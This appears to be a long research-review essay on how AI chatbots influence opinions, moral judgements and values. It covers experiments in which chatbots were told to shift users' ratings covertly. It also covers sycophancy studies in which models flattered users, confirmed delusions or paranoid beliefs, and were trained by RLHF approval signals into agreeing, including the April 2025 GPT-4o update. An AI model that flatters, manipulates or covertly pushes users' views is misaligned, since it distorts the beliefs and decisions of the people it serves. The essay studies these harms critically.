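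### The argument that attention and vigilance limit persuasion

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that AI is persuasive in experiments but doubts that this will matter as much as some people fear. He calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, and thinks it is difficult to get someone's attention and harder still to change a view they already hold.

Political scientists commonly say that a message must be received and then accepted to persuade someone. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to chatbots, using two survey experiments and a simulation of a real campaign. Simon reports the paper's estimate that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is much smaller than the low price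 of generating text might suggest, because a campaign still has to get people to talk to its chatbot. David Rand, whose own experiments found large effects, agrees that this is "a high bar to clear", according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

AI persuasion seems to have had little visible effect outside the laboratory. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency now has access to superhuman persuasion, we should see its effects, but he finds no evidence of them. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports an estimate that sponsors spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterm elections. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost, and strategists did not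 think the advertisements had been decisive.

This is weak evidence about chatbots. An advertisement can't answer objections, many of these advertisements were deliberately absurd, and a losing candidate might have lost by more without them. The lack of visible effects counts against large changes in opinion, but a shift of one percentage point would be very hard to separate from everything else that happens in an election.

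Sceptics also argue that people do not easily accept what they are told. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than most of us assume, because they check claims against what they already believe and consider whether the source is competent and honest. Costello and colleagues describe a similar view, that people respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones, which may partly explain why mass persuasion is so difficult. If so, AI should be better at spreading truths than falsehoods. But in their experiments, an AI that was free to invent evidence raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it lowered it. Listeners can judge an argument only by how strong it looks, and invented evidence can make it look strong.

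People become more careful when they have a specific reason to distrust the source. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about a misconception they held on economic policy. A short warning that the model was biased against the participant's party reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%, and participants argued back more. The warnings in the writing experiments had no such effect, possibly because people were watching for bad claims from someone else while the bias was entering through sentences they wrote themselves.

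In the economic policy experiment, however, ChatGPT was correcting errors, so vigilance helped people keep mistaken beliefs. Even with the warning, almost three-quarters of the effect remained. Vigilance seems to reduce persuasion somewhat, but it doesn't reliably help people tell good influence from bad.

### When people ask for advice

The argument about attention assumes that the persuader has to find an audience. It doesn't apply in the same way to someone who asks a chatbot what to buy or how to vote, because she has chosen the subject, wants an answer, and may have no firm view to defend.

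In an experiment reported in UC San Diego's *How much does chatbot bias influence users?*, people who read AI summaries of product reviews said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. This 32-point gap is larger than the shift from Kalla's open conversation, although no one had set out to persuade the readers. However, the stakes were low, and saying that one would buy a product is easier than paying for it. The researchers tried 18 ways of correcting the models' biases, and none worked across all models and situations.

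So far, the main limit on chatbots' influence over voting seems to be how they answer. For *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026), researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy sent the same questions through the personal ChatGPT accounts of 160 people in five states with close Senate races. Some questions stated a priority, such as the cost of childcare, and asked whom to vote for. Before the midterms, ChatGPT named a candidate as the better match in only 2 of 576 answers to these questions.

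The researchers repeated the test about a week after the election, with 167 users and the questions in the past tense. This time ChatGPT named a candidate in 34 of 616 answers (5.5%), and most of those candidates were Democrats. Before the election, 78% of its answers to requests for voting advice had cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, but none did afterwards.

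The wording may explain some of this change, since telling someone how she should have voted can no longer affect the result. But the disappearance of the citations suggests that OpenAI made special arrangements for the election and then ended them. If so, ChatGPT didn't recommend candidates partly because of a decision that OpenAI could reverse, and the scarcity of attention and the caution of voters had little to do with it.

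CITP also compared answers with and without ChatGPT's memory of the user. Memory changed the political slant of the answers slightly more than chance would. With memory, the answers leaned towards the user's own party by only 0.08 SD, which could be chance, and were not more partisan overall. These preliminary figures measure what ChatGPT wrote, not what users then believed or did.

### When one model serves a billion people

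A company whose chatbot already has a billion users doesn't have to win each person's attention. If it could repeat Kalla's result with all of them, a shift of one percentage point would be 10 million people. But the chatbot in the experiment argued against whatever view each person held, while a company pushing in one direction could only win over those who disagreed. If opinion were evenly divided, that would be about 5 million people, or half a percent of users. Because each person who switches takes one from one side and adds one to the other, the gap between the sides would change by a full percentage point, which is more than the margin in some referendums.

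This assumes that a result from one economic policy applies to other questions and other countries, and that the true effect isn't zero. Votes for well-known politicians would probably be harder to shift. Even so, the 5% calculation is different for a company in this position, because the hidden campaign would require only a change to the model's instructions. An open campaign would need about 48 million conversations to match it, and everyone would know about it.

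Scale also matters because rival campaigns tend to cancel each other out, while a slant in a widely used model pushes all its users the same way. At present, the slants of different models may partly offset each other. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's summaries of strikes and protests tended to be liberal. *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 17,790 Wikipedia articles with their counterparts in Grokipedia, which xAI produces with its Grok model. Many pairs were very similar, but where they differed, Grokipedia leaned further to the right. Such offsetting slants offer little protection if one model comes to dominate, or if people choose the model that suits their politics.

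A crude change is easy to notice. Shu and colleagues mention that Grok posted racist and antisemitic material on X after a change to its instructions permitted "politically incorrect" claims. A shift of 0.034 SD would be much harder to detect from its effects on users. A simple experiment would need about 13,600 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of finding it, roughly 13 times as many per group as in Kalla's experiment, assuming its groups were equal in size. Auditors could more easily check what the chatbot writes by sending the same questions from the accounts of people with different views, as CITP did. That could expose a hidden campaign, but only if they asked about the policy it targeted.

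## Experiments on moral judgements and personal values

A person's political opinions can change while their values stay the same, as with the voter who learned how many animals a meat tax would spare. Moral judgements seem closer to values, because calling an act wrong means applying a standard to it. In 2026, three research groups tested whether chatbots can change people's moral judgements or how much importance people give to different values. They found good evidence that a short conversation can change a moral judgement, and some evidence that the change lasts at least two weeks. The evidence that people's values changed is much weaker.

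### Five-minute conversations about wrongdoing

For their April 2026 study, Teng and colleagues recruited 53 people, with an average age of 23, at the University of Hong Kong. In each of eight rounds, participants read a one-sentence scenario, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, and rated how immoral it was from 1 to 9. They then talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the same scenario again.

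In four of the rounds the chatbot, which ran on ByteDance's Doubao model, discussed the scenario and tried to change the rating. In the four control rounds, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

The persuading chatbot was told to raise any rating below 5, the middle of the scale, and to lower any rating above 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. It was also told not to reveal which way it was pushing. To make a judgement stricter, it brought up foreseeable harm, the duties of the person's role and the range of people affected. To make one more lenient, it brought up motives, pressure from the situation and ways to put things right.

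After about two weeks, 47 participants rated the scenarios again. The table shows their average ratings.

| Chatbot's aim | People | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgement | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| More lenient judgement | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| None (unrelated chat) | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Both sets of ratings moved towards the middle of the scale, but neither average crossed the midpoint. The first row covers only 26 people because the other 21 never gave a rating below 5 to a scenario the persuading chatbot discussed.

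### Could the ratings have drifted by themselves?

Because the direction of persuasion depended on the first rating, random variation could be mistaken for persuasion. Someone who rates an act 2 may have misread it or been in a generous mood, and will probably give a higher number next time whatever happens in between. Someone who starts at 8 will probably come down a little, and both changes would count as persuasion. The steady average in the control rounds doesn't rule this out, because those rounds mix low and high first ratings, so the upward and downward drifts cancel out.

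Teng and colleagues split the control ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below. Neither group changed significantly over the five minutes, while the ratings of the discussed scenarios did. Drift is therefore unlikely to explain the immediate effect, although the difference from the control was only just statistically significant in the lenient direction.

The evidence that the effect lasted two weeks is weaker. During that time, the control ratings that had started above 5 fell significantly, although participants hadn't discussed those scenarios with the chatbot, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But the control ratings were moving closer to the lowered ones, so part of the fall from 7.48 to 6.81 would probably have happened without the discussion. To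 find out how much, one could compare the whole change, from first rating to follow-up, in discussed and undiscussed scenarios that started at the same level, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

The paper reports that the effects grew over the two weeks, from 1.58 to 2.27 SD in the stricter direction (the abstract has 2.07, apparently a misprint). This is probably a mistake, because an effect of 1.58 SD in 26 people would be far more statistically significant than the paper's own test shows. The figures fit if 1.58 is the standard deviation of the individual changes, and the researchers should have divided the average change by it. The effect would then be 0.79 SD straight after the conversation and 0.65 SD at follow-up, so it didn't grow. On the same reading, the margin of error around the 1.25-point rise is about 0.6 points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from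 about half to one and a half times the published one.

The claim that participants did not notice the influence is also doubtful. The researchers inferred it from participants' ratings of the two chatbots, which were about equally likeable and convincing. But people can like someone they know is arguing with them, and what it means to find a chat about cats convincing is unclear. Asking participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do would have been a more direct test.

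### Chatbots with opposite moral principles

Choosing the direction of persuasion at random deals with the problem of drift. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, using two versions of GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, the view that people should follow moral rules, such as a rule against killing, even when breaking them would do more good. The other argued from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall.

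The 124 participants first judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots and judged it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone again. A harmful act would lead to a better overall result in half of the dilemmas but not in the others. People who accepted harm only when it led to a better result got a high utilitarian score, and those who rejected it either way got a high deontological score.

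The two groups started with almost identical scores. Right after the conversations, people who had talked with the deontological chatbot scored 0.90 SD higher on deontology and 0.98 SD lower on utilitarianism than people who had talked with the utilitarian one. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73 SD. Drift can't explain these gaps, because it would affect both groups equally.

The gaps had shrunk by 41% and 26%, though Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight. If they kept shrinking at the same rate, roughly 35% to 55% of the effect would remain after a month, compared with 36% to 42% in the large British study of political persuasion. So these results give no sign that chatbots' effects on moral judgements last much longer than their effects on political opinions. The follow-up also used the same 20 dilemmas, so some participants may have remembered their earlier answers.

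A second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested whether the chatbots' influence extended beyond the dilemmas. It included a control group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Afterwards, everyone rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed, such as mandatory vaccination, legal euthanasia and restrictions on owning firearms. The deontological chatbot raised deontological scores by 0.77 SD compared with the control group, and this increase appeared to make people less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies. The utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian scores by 0.67 SD, but this increase had no detectable effect on willingness to vote for any of the policies.

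This is the best evidence so far that a chatbot's moral influence can spread to questions it never raised. However, the estimate combines the chatbot's effect on the moral scores with the association between those scores and support for the policies. The researchers randomised only the chatbot, so the association could have other causes. Participants got a high deontological score by repeatedly saying no to proposed acts, and all 11 policies proposed something new. Lyu and colleagues predicted the pattern, reasoning that deontological thinking makes people wary of acting. But participants who had just got used to saying no would have produced the same result, even if they cared no more about moral rules than before.

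### Value priorities after a neutral conversation

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) measured values more directly, with a questionnaire based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz treats values as broad goals that apply across many situations and compete with one another, so their relative importance is what matters. His theory arranges them in a circle of four groups, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Openness to change, which includes independence and novelty, is opposite conservation, which includes security and tradition. Self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power, is opposite self-transcendence, which covers concern for other people and the wider world.

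The questionnaire contains 57 short portraits of people who care about different things, and respondents rate how similar they are to each one, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Some people give high numbers to everything, so researchers subtract each person's average rating from their scores. Someone who answers 5 throughout then gets the same scores as someone who answers 3 throughout. For their main measure, called personal focus, Rahman and colleagues took the average for openness to change and self-enhancement and subtracted the average for the other two groups. A score of zero means a person gives both pairs equal weight.

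The experiment, published in September 2026, involved 200 American adults. Each read three real dilemmas that people had posted online, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner prefers to stay. After reading each dilemma, they wrote advice and then answered a different third of the questionnaire. They worked without AI on the first and last dilemmas. For the second, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The chatbots had instructions to help people think without recommending anything or advocating any value.

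Compared with the people who read the summary, personal focus still rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini (0.37 to 0.51 SD). Most of the increase came from self-enhancement. Participants' original ratings for self-transcendence, which reflect how much they said they cared about others, hardly changed. Those scores fell only after the researchers subtracted each person's average rating, which had gone up.

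By the end of the third dilemma, which took about six minutes, the difference had disappeared.

It isn't clear what caused the shift. Rahman and colleagues point to earlier findings that commercial models lean towards the individualistic values of Western societies, which would fit with all three pushing in the same direction. But people in the chatbot groups also spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma, and the extra thought might have caused the same shift without any AI.

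Because the change disappeared within minutes, the conversation more likely made people think about ambition for a while than changed what they cared about. That could still matter to someone who consults a chatbot just before accepting a job. In the other two experiments, ratings taken straight after a conversation may also show only what people happened to be thinking about, so the two-week follow-ups are much better evidence about values. How favourably participants rated their chatbot did not predict how far their priorities moved, which is another reason not to use ratings of the chatbot to infer whether influence took place.

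### How stable values ordinarily are

Values usually change slowly. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, used Schwartz's framework to follow 1,599 Dutch people aged 16 and over from 2008 to 2020. For each value, they ranked people by how much they cared about it and measured how well that ranking held over the 12 years. The average correlation was 0.44, where 1 would mean that nobody changed places and 0 would mean that the first ranking did not help predict the last.

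The correlation was 0.44 after 12 years, but it had already fallen to 0.53 after one year. Few people overhaul their values in a year, so most of the first-year drop is probably noise in the answers. If all of it is noise, the true correlation over 12 years is about 0.83 (0.44 divided by 0.53).

Values were least stable in the youngest generation, with a 12-year correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.47 among baby boomers. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, likewise found that Germans' values kept developing in adulthood, but more slowly than earlier in life. The participants in Hong Kong, whose average age was 23, may therefore have been easier to influence than most adults. Evidence on how stable values normally are is also limited. According to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, most studies that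 follow the same adults cover three years or less and rely on participants who were easy to recruit.

Leijen and colleagues list studies in which adults' values changed after earthquakes, a terrorist incident, migration, going to university and becoming a parent. They also cite Schwartz's view that war, famine and economic crisis can change values. They don't say how large these effects are, so the effect of a chatbot conversation can't easily be compared with them. When people choose the event, it is also hard to tell whether the event changed their values, because someone who emigrates, starts a degree or converts to a religion may already have begun to care about different things. Earthquakes and wars mostly avoid this problem, but they change a person's circumstances far more than a conversation does.

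Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments that tried to change people's value priorities, for example by having them think through their reasons for holding a value. The effects were small to medium, and after one 30-minute exercise they were still detectable four weeks later. A chatbot could easily lead someone through an exercise like that, so chatbots could probably shift value priorities at least slightly when told to try.

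### From a changed rating to a changed value

A person can judge a one-sentence scenario differently without any change in her values, because she has to imagine many of the details. Suppose the chatbot asks a participant who else might have wanted the promotion that went to the manager's relative. She pictures a hard-working colleague who missed out, and raises her rating from 3 to 5. Her idea of what happened has changed, but she may care about fairness exactly as much as before. Most of the points that the Hong Kong chatbot raised, such as harm, motives and pressure, could change ratings in this way.

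People also seem to persuade each other by appealing to values the listener already has. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) examines a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and publicly credit anyone who changes their mind. By the end of the conversation, the two people expressed more similar values in successful exchanges than in unsuccessful ones, although there was no clear difference at the first reply. The researchers interpret this to mean that successful persuaders gradually put more emphasis on what the other person cares about. The study is observational and relies on a language model to identify values in the text, so it can't show that this is why the arguments worked.

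Participants in the Hong Kong experiment also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. These ratings might have helped show whether participants' values had changed, since someone who had come to care more about fairness would probably want a harsher penalty for favouritism. Punishment ratings did not change significantly when the chatbot argued for leniency, and when it argued for strictness they had risen significantly only by the follow-up. Teng and colleagues note that the chatbot had no instructions about punishment and that people judge punishment partly on other grounds, so the ratings don't establish whether values changed.

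A better experiment would target a single value and look for effects in cases the chatbot did not mention. Impartiality would be a good choice, since three of the eight Hong Kong scenarios involved favouring friends or relatives. Researchers would randomly assign people to a chatbot that argues for impartiality, one that argues for loyalty to friends and family, or one that discusses the same scenarios without taking sides. The neutral discussion would show how much people's ratings change just from thinking about the scenarios, which a chat about cats can't show.

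One month and six months later, participants would judge new scenarios, described in enough detail that they would have to assume little. Some would involve favouritism and others unrelated wrongs, such as cruelty or theft. If the chatbot had changed only what people believed about the facts of the original cases, it should have no effect on the new ones. If it had made people stricter in general, they should judge the unrelated wrongs more harshly too. A change in how much they value impartiality should show up mainly in the new cases of favouritism. It should also affect their answers to the Schwartz questionnaire and their choices with real consequences, such as whether to give a bonus to a friend or to a stranger who did better work. Researchers could then correct the chatbot's factual errors for half of the participants and see which changes remain, the same test that would work for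 the meat-tax voter.

The experiment would have to be much larger than those in Hong Kong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 SD between two groups, researchers would need about 390 people in each group at the final follow-up. Lyu and colleagues lost 21% of their participants in three weeks, and even at that rate each group would have to start with about 500. Deliberately trying to change people's values also raises an ethical problem, which researchers could reduce by telling participants in advance that the chatbot might argue for one side. This would probably not weaken the chatbot's effect much, since a similar warning made no detectable difference in the study of conspiracy beliefs.

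## Flattery, dependence and distorted judgement in real conversations

In most experiments so far, researchers told a chatbot which way to push people's views. In ordinary use, people often set the direction themselves, for example by describing a quarrel with a partner, saying who they think was at fault, and asking whether they are right. A chatbot that agrees too readily can distort their judgement without trying to persuade them of anything. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

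### What 1.5 million conversations with Claude contained

The best evidence on how often this happens comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025.

The researchers looked for three kinds of distortion, illustrated by a woman deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot distorts her beliefs if it leads her to think, wrongly, that the forest is degraded scrubland. It distorts her value judgement if it pressures her into putting the economy ahead of the environment when those aren't her priorities. It distorts her action if the public comment she asks it to write doesn't express her position.

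A transcript rarely shows what someone really values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for distortion rather than distortion itself. A small Claude model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion. The table shows approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

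| Potential distortion | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

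At the 0.076% rate for severe distortion of beliefs, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Sharma and colleagues consider 100 million a conservative figure, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. But other chatbots may behave differently from Claude, and one person with a persistent false belief could account for many of the affected conversations.

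The severe rates are also sensitive to classification errors. Opus 4.5's rating was within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, a one-level error is enough to confuse a moderate case with a severe one. If it wrongly rated one in ten moderate cases of belief distortion as severe, those errors would make up about half of the severe total.

Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, followed by society and culture and by health, at about 5% each. In software development, which accounted for about 40% of use, the rate was below 1%. (Anthropic's summary gives slightly higher figures for the three personal topics.)

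Claude most often distorted users' beliefs by validating what they already thought, especially about what someone else was thinking or feeling. It seldom invented things outright. When it distorted value judgements, it typically judged people in the user's life, calling them "toxic" or "narcissistic". When it distorted actions, it wrote complete messages for users to send to partners or relatives. Users usually asked for all of this and rarely objected to what they got.

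### Signs of harm, and how users rated the conversations

Sharma and colleagues found signs in some transcripts that distortion had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. Signs of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of distorted actions in 0.018%. They found no signs of distorted value judgements, but this is weak evidence that none occurred. The method depends on users recognising the problem and mentioning it in the same conversation, and someone whose values have changed may not see a problem.

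The study also covered more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. Approval fell below average when there were signs, often including expressions of regret, that users' value judgements or actions had actually been distorted. But it stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief and seemed to be acting on it. Ratings can therefore miss errors that users still believe.

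People who leave ratings may not be typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a less agreeable answer. The study's evidence on trends also comes from rated conversations, in which moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although Anthropic says newer models are less sycophantic. Users may have started to confide more, or the people who leave ratings may have changed, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

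The study also cannot show lasting change, because it treats each conversation separately and does not measure the person's beliefs or values beforehand or a month later. Someone who hears from Claude that her partner is manipulative might soon forget it, or she might end the relationship. People can also ask a chatbot for a moral verdict without acquiring a new value. To find out whether such requests change people, researchers would have to follow the same users over time and compare them with users of a less agreeable chatbot.

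### How training on approval produces flattery

Sycophancy comes partly from how developers train chatbots. In a post-training process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's replies and choose the ones they prefer. A reward model learns to predict these choices and scores each reply. Further training then makes high-scoring replies more likely.

If people prefer agreement, a reward model trained on their preferences will score it higher. In the experiments in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated an objective chatbot 3.66 out of 5 on respect and the most sycophantic version 4.47. But they exchanged about the same number of messages with each, so higher ratings don't necessarily mean more use.

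*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains mathematically how training can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a strong habit in the model. Suppose a user says something false and, 60% of the time (an invented figure), raters choose the reply that agrees over the one that corrects it. In the standard model of such choices, the reward for agreeing is then higher by the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

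Idealised training multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is how strongly training pushes towards high rewards. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. In this example, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of 1.5^β. A model that originally agreed half the time would agree 60% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10, even though the raters favoured agreement by only 60 to 40.

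The result also depends on how often the model agreed with the falsehood to begin with. A model that originally agreed once in 1,000 replies would still agree less than 1% of the time at β = 5. Amplification is therefore greatest where the model could easily have answered either way, so personal advice is probably more vulnerable than arithmetic.

Shapira and colleagues found in their own tests that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this changed the models' behaviour in every set-up they tried. Rewards do not always have this effect. Sharma and colleagues generated 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite distortion, then used one of Anthropic's reward models to select among them. Selecting higher-scoring replies did not make distorting answers much more or less common.

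The last step depends on the user. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes the concern that people will take a chatbot's support at face value and conclude that they should go even further in the direction they were already leaning. They may then return with a stronger version of the same view, which the chatbot also supports. Most of the belief-distorting patterns in the Claude study escalated this way during the conversation, whereas value judgements and actions more often stayed at the same level.

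### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The company acknowledges in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

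The update had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI likewise said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This fits the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe, but because OpenAI made several changes at once, the incident doesn't show how much the new reward contributed.

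It does show how a company can miss sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for it in its release process. The update did well on the other automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction. It therefore judged the update partly by user approval, the same kind of signal that had helped to cause the problem.

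### Trials of flattering advice

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. Some of these answers may have been reasonable disagreement with the forum, since the posts were chosen so that the forum sided with none of the posters. However, on general advice questions, where people endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time, the models did so far more often.

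The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked with the sycophantic one rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

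In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in someone else's dilemma and read a single reply. The effects were larger and did not depend on whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, or on whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people also rated sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality.

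In these imagined dilemmas, the non-sycophantic reply agreed with the forum that the person was in the wrong, so the difference between the groups combines the effects of flattery and criticism. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues separated the two in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) by using a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so the results don't conflict, but some of the harm in the earlier experiments may have come from a lack of criticism rather than from praise.

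### Weeks of advice and companionship

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. They assigned each person a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical support could do harm, so the results may overstate the effect of more ordinary conversations.

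By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale than that of people with the neutral chatbot (0.19 SD). They were also less satisfied with their real social interactions, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 (0.20 SD). The researchers suggest that the chatbot made people feel understood with so little effort that real conversations seemed less rewarding.

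The study did not find several other possible harms. People who used the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with others as those who used the neutral one, felt about as well understood by other people, and were just as willing to admit that they might be wrong. They were no more certain of their views, and their emotional well-being was no different. However, the chatbot kept no memory between conversations, and the study lasted only three weeks, while people may use chatbots for years.

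In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best, but did not say its advice was more useful. If a company let people choose their chatbot's style, many would probably choose one that flatters them.

Studies of companionship have produced mixed results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to use a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. It found no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. After one and two weeks, the chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others, which counts against the idea that companion chatbots quickly replace people's wish for human company.

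In the four-week trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), participants became more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and used it in more problematic ways. They also became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with real people. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain the changes in loneliness and socialising.

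*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) tested chatbots that sought a relationship with the user to varying degrees. 1,506 British adults had a single conversation, and 2,028 signed up for repeated sessions. According to Sharma and colleagues, the trial found no discernible long-term benefit to psychological or social well-being. Any comfort such a chatbot gives may therefore be brief, but this finding does not show that it harms most users.

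### Reports of delusions

The most alarming reports concern people who develop or deepen delusions while talking with a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 viewpoint article in *JMIR Mental Health*, by Alexandre Hudon and Emmanuel Stip, on delusional experiences that emerge during chatbot use. A viewpoint article can describe a clinical concern but can't establish how common it is.

Developers have documented similar conversations. In the Claude study, some users described increasingly elaborate plots against them by relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies. Claude called ordinary coincidences proof and wrote "CONFIRMED". It rarely suggested that these users see a professional. Other users came to believe they were prophets or divine beings. One group of about 50 cases included people who had cancelled subscriptions, sent confrontational messages or ended relationships because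 of false beliefs, and most of them still held those beliefs.

The rate of 1 in 1,300 is per conversation, not per person, and includes conversations in which Claude simply invented information, so it is not a rate of delusion. A model also can't diagnose a user from a transcript, because someone who says a colleague is following her may be ill, writing fiction or telling the truth.

Even if a user's delusion were confirmed, the chatbot might not have caused it. A person who is becoming ill may sleep less, withdraw from friends and spend whole nights with a chatbot, so heavy use could be an early symptom. Also, if one person in 5,000 had a first psychotic episode each year (an invented figure), a chatbot with a billion users would have 200,000 users who had one, even if it had no effect on anyone's mental health, and many of their transcripts would look alarming.

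A chatbot could still make an existing illness worse. Friends often question a strange belief, and a chatbot that confirms it late at night removes some of that resistance. To test this, researchers would need medical records that show when symptoms began, and would have to compare similar people who used more and less sycophantic models. They could not ethically assign people at risk of psychosis to a chatbot that confirms delusions, but they might be able to make a fair comparison if a company gradually released a less sycophantic model.

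### Influence that nobody intends

Sycophancy can arise without anyone wanting to change anyone's mind. Raters choose the replies they like, a company trains its model on those choices, and users ask for reassurance. Sycophancy is therefore harder to detect than the hidden persuasion in Kalla's field experiment, where an investigator could have read the chatbot's instructions and seen which view it was promoting.

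To detect the effect of flattery on opinions, researchers would have to measure how far people move from their own starting points, compared with a control group. Looking for a shift in average opinion would not work. Suppose half of a chatbot's users favour a meat tax and half oppose it, and flattery moves each person five points further in the direction they already lean. The two sides end up ten points further apart, but the average stays the same.

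A chatbot's behaviour is easier to test than its effects on users. An auditor could describe the same quarrel twice, once from each person's side, and ask who was at fault. If the chatbot tells each person that they were right and the other was wrong, it has misled at least one of them. The Princeton test of ChatGPT's political answers worked similarly and found no clear lean towards the user's party. That is mildly reassuring about voting advice, but it is weak evidence about quarrels, where the chatbot usually has only the user's account.

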